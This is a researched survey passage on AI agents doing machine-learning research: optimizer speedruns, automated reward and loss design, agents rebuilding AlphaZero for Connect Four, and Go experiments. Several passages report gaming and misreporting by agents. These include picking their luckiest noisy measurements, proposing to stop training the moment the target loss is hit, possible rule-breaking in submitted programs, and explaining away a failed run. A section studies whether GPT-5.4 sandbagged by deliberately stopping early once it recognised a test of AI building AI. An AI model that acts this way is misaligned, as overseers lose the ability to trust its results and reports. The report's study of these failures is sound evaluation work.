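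Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the strong ones were better at judging whether an idea had worked. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after a bad result on one seed, and discarded small gains that would not set a record on their own. Some also treated failures caused by their own bugs as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, a way of rescaling the optimizer's updates, because of bugs in its scaling code.

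Stronger models ran borderline recipes on three seeds and used the full eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After adding a component, they repeated the ablations and removed whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record because a new normalization had made them useless.

The agents also retried ideas that had failed. After the rest of the recipe had changed, Opus 5 returned to β2, the setting that controls how far back one of the optimizer's running averages reaches, and this time it produced a record. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

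The agents' instructions gave slightly too high an estimate of the seed noise, which is the variation in loss between random seeds. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that repeating the same code with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPUs do not always perform calculations in exactly the same way. This variation is much smaller than the seed noise. An agent can therefore train two recipes on the same seed and subtract one loss from the other, which cancels most of the seed's effect and reveals differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect.

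Several models used small simulations to investigate a problem before running more training. Kimi K3's first attempt at an optimizer called SOAP ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for Muon, the baseline's optimizer. K3 reproduced the failure on a toy problem and found that SOAP's updates pointed almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the loss. K3 rejected SOAP only after a repair had lowered the loss to 3.57, which was still worse than Muon's.

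Another simulation concerned Muon itself, which adjusts each matrix of parameters so that every direction in it gets roughly equal weight, using a quick approximate formula. K3 found coefficients for this formula that made the weights almost exactly equal in the simulation, but the training loss was slightly worse, at 3.28895 against 3.28684. K3 then revised its hypothesis. If these were single runs on different seeds, though, the gap is only a little larger than ordinary noise.

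### Few new ideas

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes combined better schedules, limits on update size, parameter averaging near the end of training, and other techniques that resemble published ones. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the speedrun leaves little room for new methods or the models cannot invent them.

An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), tested novelty directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same track for two weeks with internet access. They did about 10,000 training runs, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. In one phase, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the other phases, they relied heavily on entries that people had recently posted, and they fell behind when they didn't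 look for new entries.

GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 in August, when it had no internet access. Access to human ideas probably explains a good part of the difference, although the August run was also much shorter, and people intervened about a hundred times in May, mostly to check on progress.

The May agents also made the mistakes that Wen and colleagues had found in human studies. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, and GPT-5.5 stopped some runs before the learning rate had decayed. They kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Prime Intellect had Opus 4.7 thoroughly prune its best recipe and retune some settings, the recipe needed about 20 fewer steps. Both agents' final recipes used SOAP for some layers, which suggests that K3's later rejection of SOAP applied only to the recipe it had tried.

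### How agents' records compare with human ones

On the original track, people set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR used Claude Code to help classify the records by how obvious each idea was and where it came from. A shallow record might adopt a new software library or change one setting, a moderate one adapts a known technique in a way that takes expertise, and a deep one introduces a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one. METR reserved its highest category, breakthrough, for inventions that others adopted widely, such as Muon, which first appeared in the speedrun's third record.

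Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. The first 20 records mostly applied published techniques, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records introduced new ideas.

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each jointly with a person. METR rated all four shallow to moderate, and all used imported or adapted ideas. According to *Aster* (2026), the first three made training 1.3%, 0.9% and 1.6% faster. Six human records that METR later examined in detail averaged 1.6%, about the same. The fourth agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR found the agents' records similar to randomly chosen recent human records, and four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas.

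Contamination makes such records harder to interpret, because a model's training data may already describe an improvement. When METR (2026) started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and added a technique from a later record. METR discarded those runs and started again from a March 2026 record. It also asked each model about records set after that one, and none could identify any.

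The official history also has a survivorship problem because it lists only successes and leaves out failed attempts, computing cost and the amount of human direction. METR's new runs, reported in July, make up for some of this because they include everything the agents tried. Six models worked on the original track for up to five days and $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but they had picked the luckiest of many noisy measurements, and the gains vanished when METR ran their solutions at least 40 more times. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

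The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of these two models' ideas good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. The best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which it found by timing each step. One rejected change, by Opus 4.8, ended training as soon as the loss first reached the target.

To compare costs, METR estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would have made the same improvement for the same money. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record. At that price, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Money beyond those amounts was better spent on people. The horizons depend heavily on the $2,500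 figure. At $1,000 per 1% gain, both fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. Experiments made up most of the cost, and the agents used their chips wastefully.

METR also cautions that a recipe that suits a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. The same doubt applies to *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), in which an agent's modified optimizers beat both AdamW and Muon on a 124-million-parameter model, even though the result held across seeds and a broader hyperparameter sweep. Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Even so, the developers of the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon.

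## Can an agent choose the objective a model is trained on?

In the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, agents could change how the model learned but not what it had to learn. In other projects, agents write the training objective itself. Researchers use "objective" for three things: the research goal (such as a robot that walks well over rough ground), the score for comparing versions (such as how closely the robot keeps to a commanded speed), and the training loss or reward. The Shakespeare study used the same formula for the training loss and the comparison score, but in robotics the two usually differ. Agents now often write the loss or reward, sometimes write the comparison score, and seldom choose the goal.

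In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe the design of a reward as a search for

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that comes out of training with reward $R$, and $F$ is the comparison score. Training on $F$ directly often fails. If a robot hand gets a point only when it has finished turning a cup, it may never get one by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. The reward therefore gives partial credit along the way, and it is easy to give credit for the wrong thing. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners designed their rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered the results less than optimal.

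### A robot that learns to fall

Suppose a two-legged robot earns one point for every meter its body moves forward, and each attempt ends after 10 seconds or when it falls. An untrained robot moves its joints almost at random. It never walks by chance, but it sometimes stands still, sometimes topples forward, and sometimes takes a few clumsy steps before falling. If toppling moves its body a meter forward, that earns more than anything else it has tried, so the robot learns to throw itself forward.

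One repair is to add $b$ points for every second the robot stays upright:

| Behavior | Meters forward | Seconds upright | Reward, b = 0 | Reward, b = 1 | Reward, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Fall forward at once | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Clumsy steps, then fall | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Walk steadily | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11 |

With $b = 1$ the robot no longer gains by falling, but it learns to stand still, because that earns twice as much as its first clumsy steps. With $b = 0.1$ those steps earn the most of the three things it can already do, and further training can turn them into a walk. For this to work in this example, $b$ has to be between about 0.06 and 0.13. Steady walking earns the most under all three rewards, but training compares only behaviors that the robot has tried.

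### Writing the reward in a loop

Eureka automated this kind of repair with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions as code.
2. The system trains a policy with each one and measures $F$.
3. It takes the best reward and lists how $F$ and each term of the reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 revised rewards.

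Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds. The list in step 3 matters because a single score doesn't show which term needs fixing. When GPT-4 was given only $F$, average scores fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the team tested this.

One of GPT-4's rewards was for a robot hand that turns an object to a target position. The first draft added the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, so it rewarded the hand for keeping away. After revision the reward was

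$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30\delta} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p(\omega)$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the object's orientation, $d$ is the fingertip distance and $\omega$ is how fast the object spins. The distance term is now largest when the hand touches the object. But the new penalty $p(\omega)$ equals $e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$ above a speed of 0.5 and zero below it, so it shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1.5 it has almost vanished. A reward can evidently be good enough to publish with one term working backwards.

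In *Eureka*, GPT-4 wrote reward functions that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, by an average of 52% on a normalized scale. The training settings suited the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive, but GPT-4 had up to 400 tries at each task. *RF-Agent* (2026) replaces Eureka's greedy choice with a tree search, but the method still takes a lot of compute because every candidate reward needs its own training run.

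### A four-legged robot in 2026

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Anthropic's Claude train a simulated four-legged robot to follow commanded speeds over rough ground. A person set the broad topic of each phase. The agent edited the rewards and the terrain, ran more than 70 experiments in 14 waves on four GPUs, and stopped the runs that failed.

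Claude found four reward terms in public code that were missing from the project, and invented none of its own: a reward for moving diagonally opposite legs together, a penalty for feet that spend unequal time in the air, a penalty for asymmetric joints, and a term for foot contact when the robot has no command to move. Most of the work was in balancing the weights. In one early run, large penalties on tilt, body height and contact forces produced a robot that fell in every episode, probably because the penalties for each second upright outweighed the rewards, so falling early gave the best total. The best run, which came later, used equally large penalties on tilt and height, but had stronger rewards for following commands and a much smaller contact penalty.

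One robot also learned to survive by standing still. It was trained with a method called HIM, while a robot trained on the same reward and terrain with PPO, a standard method, learned to walk. A reward that works with one learning algorithm may therefore fail with another.

The best run had a velocity error of 0.263, and the robot stayed up for the whole episode 97% of the time. Better rewards explain only part of the drop from 0.38, the lowest error in wave 3, because in wave 6 the agent also made the terrain easier by removing boxes and stairs that kept freezing the simulator. On the smoother ground the error fell from 0.29 to 0.263. When the agent repeated the best recipe, it got exactly the same error, but the runs may have shared a random seed. If they did, the repeat can't be used to estimate how much of the drop from 0.29 was noise.

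Agents don't always train a policy when they could. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents robot tasks and let them steer the robot directly, write a control program or train a policy. Only six of 1,489 sampled attempts trained one. However, one version of a soccer match between humanoid robots came with a graphics processor, a reinforcement learning library and an example of training. Under conditions that imitated a real robot, 17 of 20 attempts at that version trained a policy, and four of them won. None of the 20 attempts without these resources won. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with a walking program it had written by hand.

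### Searching for a new loss

Agents can search for loss formulas in much the same way. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, did this for preference optimization, a late stage of chatbot training. The data are pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is $f(\beta\rho)$, with

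$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives an answer now, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\beta$ is a hyperparameter. $\rho$ starts at zero and grows as the model shifts toward preferred answers. The standard method, DPO, uses $f(x) = \log(1+e^{-x})$, which falls steadily as $\rho$ grows.

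GPT-4 wrote a new $f$ as code, and the system trained a model with seven billion parameters on it and scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 also graded. GPT-4 then saw the score and proposed another formula. After about 100 formulas, Lu and colleagues tested the best ones on other tasks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's:

| Loss | Score during the search (out of 10) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
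|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% |

DBAQL scored highest in the search but did no better than DPO on the new task. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP as their main result after seeing how it did on the other tasks, so those tasks are a weaker held-out test. The win rates also have standard errors of about one percentage point. With AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, DiscoPOP scored 14.8%, the team's own DPO model 12.8%, and a DPO model released by others 14.7%. DiscoPOP therefore beat the team's DPO model by about as much as the other DPO model did.

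DiscoPOP's formula is strange:

$$f(x) = (1-\sigma(x/0.05))\log(1+e^{-x}) + \sigma(x/0.05)\,e^{-x}$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1. At the start, with $x = \beta\rho = 0$, the loss is 0.85. A small step toward the preferred answer ($x = 0.1$) raises it to 0.87, and a small step toward the rejected answer ($x = -0.1$) lowers it to 0.79. Near the starting point, then, the loss pushes the model the wrong way. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may help by adding some randomness, but they also found that training became stuck when $\beta$ was very low and collapsed when it was high. The search had used only $\beta = 0.05$.

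A more recent search, by Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, started from GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several answers to a question, gives each a reward $r_i$, and reinforces it according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gemini 3 Pro noticed a flaw in one of its own variants of this formula. Suppose a wrong answer in the right format gets 0 and a badly formatted one gets −1. In a group with four of each, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the wrong answers. The agent's repair was to compute the average only over correctly formatted answers, which gives the wrong ones zero.

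The search covered 64 algorithms, including GRPO. The best one raised a small math model's overall score from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70% of that gain came from AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, where the number of problems the model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 8 to 13. The model never trained on these problems, but the search used the overall score to choose which algorithms to develop, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

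### How well agents do on standard tasks

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 research tasks from published papers, including three about losses and two about rewards. A score of 0 matches the unimproved baseline, and about 80 matches the source paper's solution. In one loss task, the agent must stop a model's answers from becoming too uniform during GRPO training. It may change only the code that computes the loss. It has eight GPUs, 48 hours and three submissions, and it cannot see the scoring program.

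| Model | Loss design | Reward design | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.0 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the solution | 22.7 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.6 | 0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Wu and colleagues think agents did worse on loss design than on data tasks because a slightly wrong loss can ruin a whole training run, while a dataset can still be useful with some errors. Many failures had little to do with the loss formulas, though. GPT-5 kept checking on its training runs until it ended them early, and Kimi-K2 mostly wrote code that didn't work. Even when given the solution, Claude Sonnet 4 got less than a third of the way to the published results.

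The low scores come from 2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do. But the gap between tuning and invention remained in May 2026. *MLS-Bench* (2026) found that agents running models such as Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed to match the strongest human methods when they had to implement a new algorithm. Agents, especially those running weaker models, were better at adjusting parameters and applying known techniques than at inventing new ones.

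### When the agent also sets the score

An agent that writes both the reward and the comparison score can appear to succeed at anything, because every policy maximizes some $F$. For example, it could train the two-legged robot with $b = 1$, get a robot that stands still, and give it a perfect score by defining success as seconds without a fall.

Using the total reward as the score leads to the same problem. Late in the quadruped study, Claude raised the reward weights for following commands from 7.0 and 3.5 to 8.0 and 4.0. Total reward rose from 153 to 174, the highest of any run that Khandelwal and Gupta list, but the velocity error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. Larger weights give more reward for the same behavior. Claude avoided this mistake because it compared runs by velocity error, which doesn't depend on the weights.

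It is safer to fix $F$ before the search and keep it out of the agent's reach, as InnovatorBench does with its hidden scoring programs and Wang and colleagues do with a separate verifier. But two separate programs can still contain the same mistake. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports tasks in which the reference solution and the verifier derived the answer in the same way, so a shared mistake passed the check and every correct answer failed. It now accepts a task's difficulty only after an independent check substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. Outsiders often cannot run such checks because developers who release a research agent typically leave out a runnable version of its training reward, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

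A score that people fixed in advance can also fail to capture what they want. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what to improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward using those comments instead of $F$. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting humanoid and the one that Eureka had optimized for $F$. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with the person's comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily.

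## Can an agent build a self-play learner from scratch?

The rules of a board game determine who won, so nobody has to design the reward. But the result comes only at the end, and it doesn't show which of several dozen moves were good. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, addresses this with self-play. Its predecessor AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a win to be at least ten years away. By April 2026, a coding agent could build a small version of AlphaZero for a simpler game in three hours.

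### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero no knowledge of a game except its rules. The program consists of a neural network and a tree search. For a position $s$, the network outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a value $v$, which estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

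1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a search, guided by the network, and it favors the moves that the search tried most often.
2. It stores each position with the share of the search that went to each move, $\pi$, and the final result of the game, $z$.
3. It trains the network to predict $\pi$ and $z$.
4. It uses the updated network for the next games.

The search looks several moves ahead, so the shares it gives to moves are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training the network to match them improves the guess, which in turn makes the next search better. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with coding agents, says in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*) that this works so smoothly because the search suggests an improvement at every move, so the program can learn without first stumbling on a win. Language models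 that practice on problems set by copies of themselves have no such search to learn from.

Each search consists of many simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, $N(s,a)$ is how often it has tried the move, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves. This resembles the tree-search rule that some research agents use to choose scripts, with $c$ again controlling exploration, but here the network's probability multiplies the exploration bonus. The search therefore spends little time on moves that look bad to the network.

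When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages along the path. It flips the estimate's sign at each step, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

### One step in Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four pieces wins. Here X is to move (the top four rows are empty):

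```
.  .  O  O  .  .  .
.  X  X  X  O  .  .
1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

X can win immediately in column 1. Suppose a half-trained network has missed this and prefers column 4. After 16 simulations, with $c = 1$, the search might look like this:

| Column | Network's probability | Times tried | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.240 | 0.340 |
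| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

The other four columns share the remaining probability of 0.11, and each one's total is also 0.11. Column 1 is now narrowly ahead, so the search tries it for the first time, which ends the game. The rules give this position a value of +1, so the average for column 1 rises from 0 to 1. No other column can catch up soon, so if the search runs for 100 simulations, column 1 gets the last 84. The shares $\pi$ are then 0.84 for column 1, 0.12 for column 4 and 0.04 for column 5.

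X plays column 1 and wins, so $z = 1$. The training loss for the position is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The last term discourages large parameters $\theta$, with a strength set by $\lambda$. If the network had estimated $v = 0.2$, the first term is 0.64 and the second is

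$$-(0.84\log 0.09 + 0.12\log 0.50 + 0.04\log 0.30) \approx 2.15$$

A training step changes the network's raw score for each column in proportion to $\pi_a - p_a$. This difference is +0.75 for column 1, −0.38 for column 4 and −0.26 for column 5. The step also raises the value estimate toward 1. In the next similar position, the search will probably try the winning move much earlier.

DeepMind repeated this with AlphaZero, using 5,000 specialized chips to play games and 64 more to train the network. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, and later played 100 games against it without losing.

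### Three hours on a home computer

In April 2026, a team with a single consumer graphics card published a benchmark in which agents had to build an AlphaZero-style player for Connect Four. Each agent got three hours on an ordinary desktop computer and a short description of the task, but no starting code or research papers. It could access only its own model's service and sites for installing software over the internet. The instructions prohibited including a perfect solver in the finished player.

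The team tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro eight times each. It then held a round-robin tournament among the 32 resulting programs, 16 more from a follow-up experiment with GPT-5.4, and a solver by Pascal Pons that computes the exact outcome of any position. Every pair played four games, and each side moved first in two.

The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

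$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The team chose the strengths that made the tournament's results most likely, then rescaled them so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. It set the solver's rating at 2,000, so a program rated 1,600 should beat the solver about once in 11 games.

| Model | Programs that beat the solver when moving first | Average network size (parameters) |
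|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 8 | 518,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 8 | 1,790,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 668,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 491,000 |

Mathematicians have solved Connect Four, and the first player can always win. Beating the solver when moving first therefore tests a program's accuracy. The solver delays defeat as long as possible, up to the first player's 21st piece, and it makes no mistakes, so a program that gives the win away once cannot get it back. However, most repeated games were identical move for move, so a win shows that a program played one difficult line correctly. It may still make mistakes in other positions.

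Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.4 and Gemini is too large to be luck. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is less certain. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or 16% after correcting for the number of comparisons the team made.

Four of the eight Opus 4.7 programs had ratings equal to or above the solver's. The solver plays perfectly, but the ratings also depend on results against weak opponents. When the solver moved second, it won only 62 of 96 games, while these four programs each won at least 70. The solver chooses moves that delay a theoretical loss, even if they are easy to answer. The team thinks programs trained by self-play are better at leading imperfect opponents into mistakes.

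Gemini's results were the most erratic. Three of its programs failed in the tournament because they used absolute file paths, which the instructions prohibited. In another trial, its network learned to draw every game against itself. With perfect play, the first player wins Connect 4, so the draws were evidence of a problem. Gemini instead took them as mathematical confirmation that training had succeeded, "since perfect Connect 4 is theoretically a draw."

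The team also suspects that some finished programs used techniques other than the search and training it asked for. It could not check every program, so the scores may partly reflect rule-breaking. Even so, agents improved quickly. No leading agent could do the task reliably in January, and by April the team considered it nearly too easy.

### Why did GPT-5.4 stop early?

GPT-5.4 used an average of only 0.92 hours of the three it was allowed, although the instructions told agents to keep going until more time would not help. The team considered three explanations. GPT-5.4 might have read an ambiguous instruction differently from the other models. The prompt, which the team had written with help from Claude, might have led it to try less hard. Or it might have recognized that it was being tested on whether AI can build AI and deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging.

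The team then ran 16 more trials with short, casual messages from someone who wanted a program to play against a friend. The person said they were going to the gym and taking a nap, and would be back in about three hours. In half the trials, they added that the project was really a test for recursive self-improvement, the ability of AI systems to build better AI systems.

GPT-5.4 worked for an average of 2.73 hours without that remark and 1.89 hours with it. Both are significantly longer than 0.92 hours, but the difference between them could easily be chance. These results fit the sandbagging explanation but don't support it much. The casual messages changed the length, the tone and the apparent purpose of the task, and the absent friend gave GPT-5.4 an obvious reason to keep working for three hours. The extra time also didn't produce significantly stronger players.

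### Jang's Go experiments

Go is much harder than Connect Four. The standard board has 361 points, and no one knows what perfect play looks like. Jang, who had led AI at the robotics company 1X Technologies, worked on a Go program during a sabbatical, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Between December 2025 and April 2026, he and Claude ran more than 200 experiments.

Jang made a standard command for running experiments. When he typed it with a question, Claude created a dated folder, wrote the experiment as a single script and ran it. Claude saved the data and figures in simple formats, then wrote a report on what it had found and what was still unknown. In later sessions, Claude could read these reports before choosing what to try. A separate command let Claude work on its own to optimize a metric, such as validation loss or moves per second.

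Claude needed little help within an experiment. Jang would leave it working overnight, read the reports in the morning and ask for five more investigations. But his requests could be very specific. In one, he fixed the network at about 10 million parameters, set a computing budget for each training run and asked for ten runs in a row, with Claude choosing each one based on the earlier results. He also had Claude supervise training by hand, stopping to comment whenever a round looked unstable, which he found caught problems early.

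Jang still decided which direction to pursue and when to give up on it. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the models were good at tuning and at carrying out almost any experiment he described, but poor at choosing the next experiment or noticing that a whole line of work made no sense. He often had to find faults in the system himself by asking Claude the right question. He grouped his experiments into 42 lines of work and judged that 21 had succeeded, 19 had mixed results and two had failed. With so many mixed results, someone had to keep deciding whether to continue. Jang expected that newer models might do better at this.

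The best networks first learned from games by KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, and then improved by playing themselves. Jang estimated that the project took 3,000 GPU-hours, compared with 12,000 for KataGo, but that figure is preliminary, and his program benefited from computing that KataGo's developers had already done. Most of the work was not self-play from scratch, but in late April he added a version that used only self-play.

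The program's final strength is also unclear. Jang's tutorial reports 80 wins in 104 games against KataGo. But in *AutoGo*, the public release of the code, Jang says his best model "plays OK" and misjudges which groups of stones are alive. He attributes these misjudgments to the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules it trained on. These rules are convenient for computers because they count every stone left on the board as alive, even one that human players would agree is lost.

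Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a weak player can beat a strong one. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program that won 99% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It scattered weak stones through KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them, so the territory did not count. Jang's program may not have won this way, but a win rate against KataGo is weaker evidence than a win against a perfect solver. People can play against the program on the AutoGo website, but the site removes dead stones before scoring, which differs from the rule the program learned.

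### Does rebuilding a breakthrough show research ability?

Building a self-play system is a demanding test of engineering because the errors are often silent. If an agent forgets to flip the sign when it updates the averages, the search will favor moves that help the opponent. The program will still run, play legal games and produce a training loss. The agent has to notice that the player is weak, find the faulty part and leave enough time for training. The Connect Four agents did this from an empty folder, while agents in many other benchmarks start with working code.

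As in the NanoGPT speedrun, however, contamination is a problem, because the AlphaZero papers and many tutorials and copies of the code are public. Jang found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a sensible data structure for the tree search when he simply asked for one. The Connect Four team kept its task description short, hoping to test research judgment, but the description still named the method. The team acknowledges that rebuilding an old system doesn't necessarily show that an agent can do new research.

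The other three models were presumably trained on the same papers, so knowledge of the papers can't explain all of the results. The differences must come partly from how well each agent wrote, tested and tuned its program in the time available.

The larger difference from original research is that the agents knew the method would work. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, recalled a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a strong belief in an idea helps a researcher decide whether a failure comes from a bug or from the idea. An agent rebuilding AlphaZero has good reason to keep looking for the bug. Grok 4.5 didn't know whether row normalization would work in the speedrun, and it gave up on the idea because of its own bugs. Agents would therefore probably handle an untested idea less well than their success at rebuilding a known method suggests.

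The Connect Four team values the benchmark mainly as an early warning, since agents should be able to repeat past breakthroughs before they can speed up AI research. Because agents have nearly solved the Connect Four task, the team is considering larger games such as Othello.

Jang also suggests using Go to test an agent's understanding. Before an experiment, the agent would predict how a change will affect the program's win rate, or how the program's strength will grow with more computing power. Playing the games would then show whether the prediction was right. If no one had tried the change before, the agent could not rely on a remembered answer.

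## How do language models learn from problems set by copies of themselves?

The rules of chess gave AlphaZero both problems to solve and a way to score its play. Language has no built-in opponent, rules or winner, so a self-play system for language models needs a source of problems and a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct.

In most systems, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them, and both are usually the same model with different instructions. Reinforcement learning normally relies on large collections of problems and answers that people compile, which are expensive to make and eventually become too easy. A proposer could keep writing new problems that suit the solver's current ability.

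### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the verifier. Every problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to supply the rest. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, so that the input [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20. This triplet can lead to three kinds of problem:

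- *Deduction:* given the program and the input, predict the output, 20.
- *Abduction:* given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. The list [2, 4] is as good an answer as the original one.
- *Induction:* given a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. Python then tests it on other inputs as well.

Training starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. The model first writes a stock of simple triplets without learning anything from them. It then repeats four steps:

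1. The proposer looks at a few earlier triplets and writes a different program with an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, import potentially harmful packages, or give different outputs on two runs. Python's output becomes the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't need to know it.
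3. The same model, now acting as the solver, attempts each problem, and Python checks the answers.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and a training step updates the parameters they share.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

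If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, $s$ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven. The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never solves, and it receives a penalty for invalid output.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, although the formula pays most for a problem that the solver gets right only once. The description is still roughly correct because luck plays a part. If the solver has a probability $q$ of succeeding on each attempt, the proposer's expected reward over eight attempts is

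$$(1-q) - (1-q)^8$$

The second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail. The expected reward peaks at 0.65 when $q$ is about 0.26. For a very hard problem with $q = 0.05$, the expected reward is 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts.

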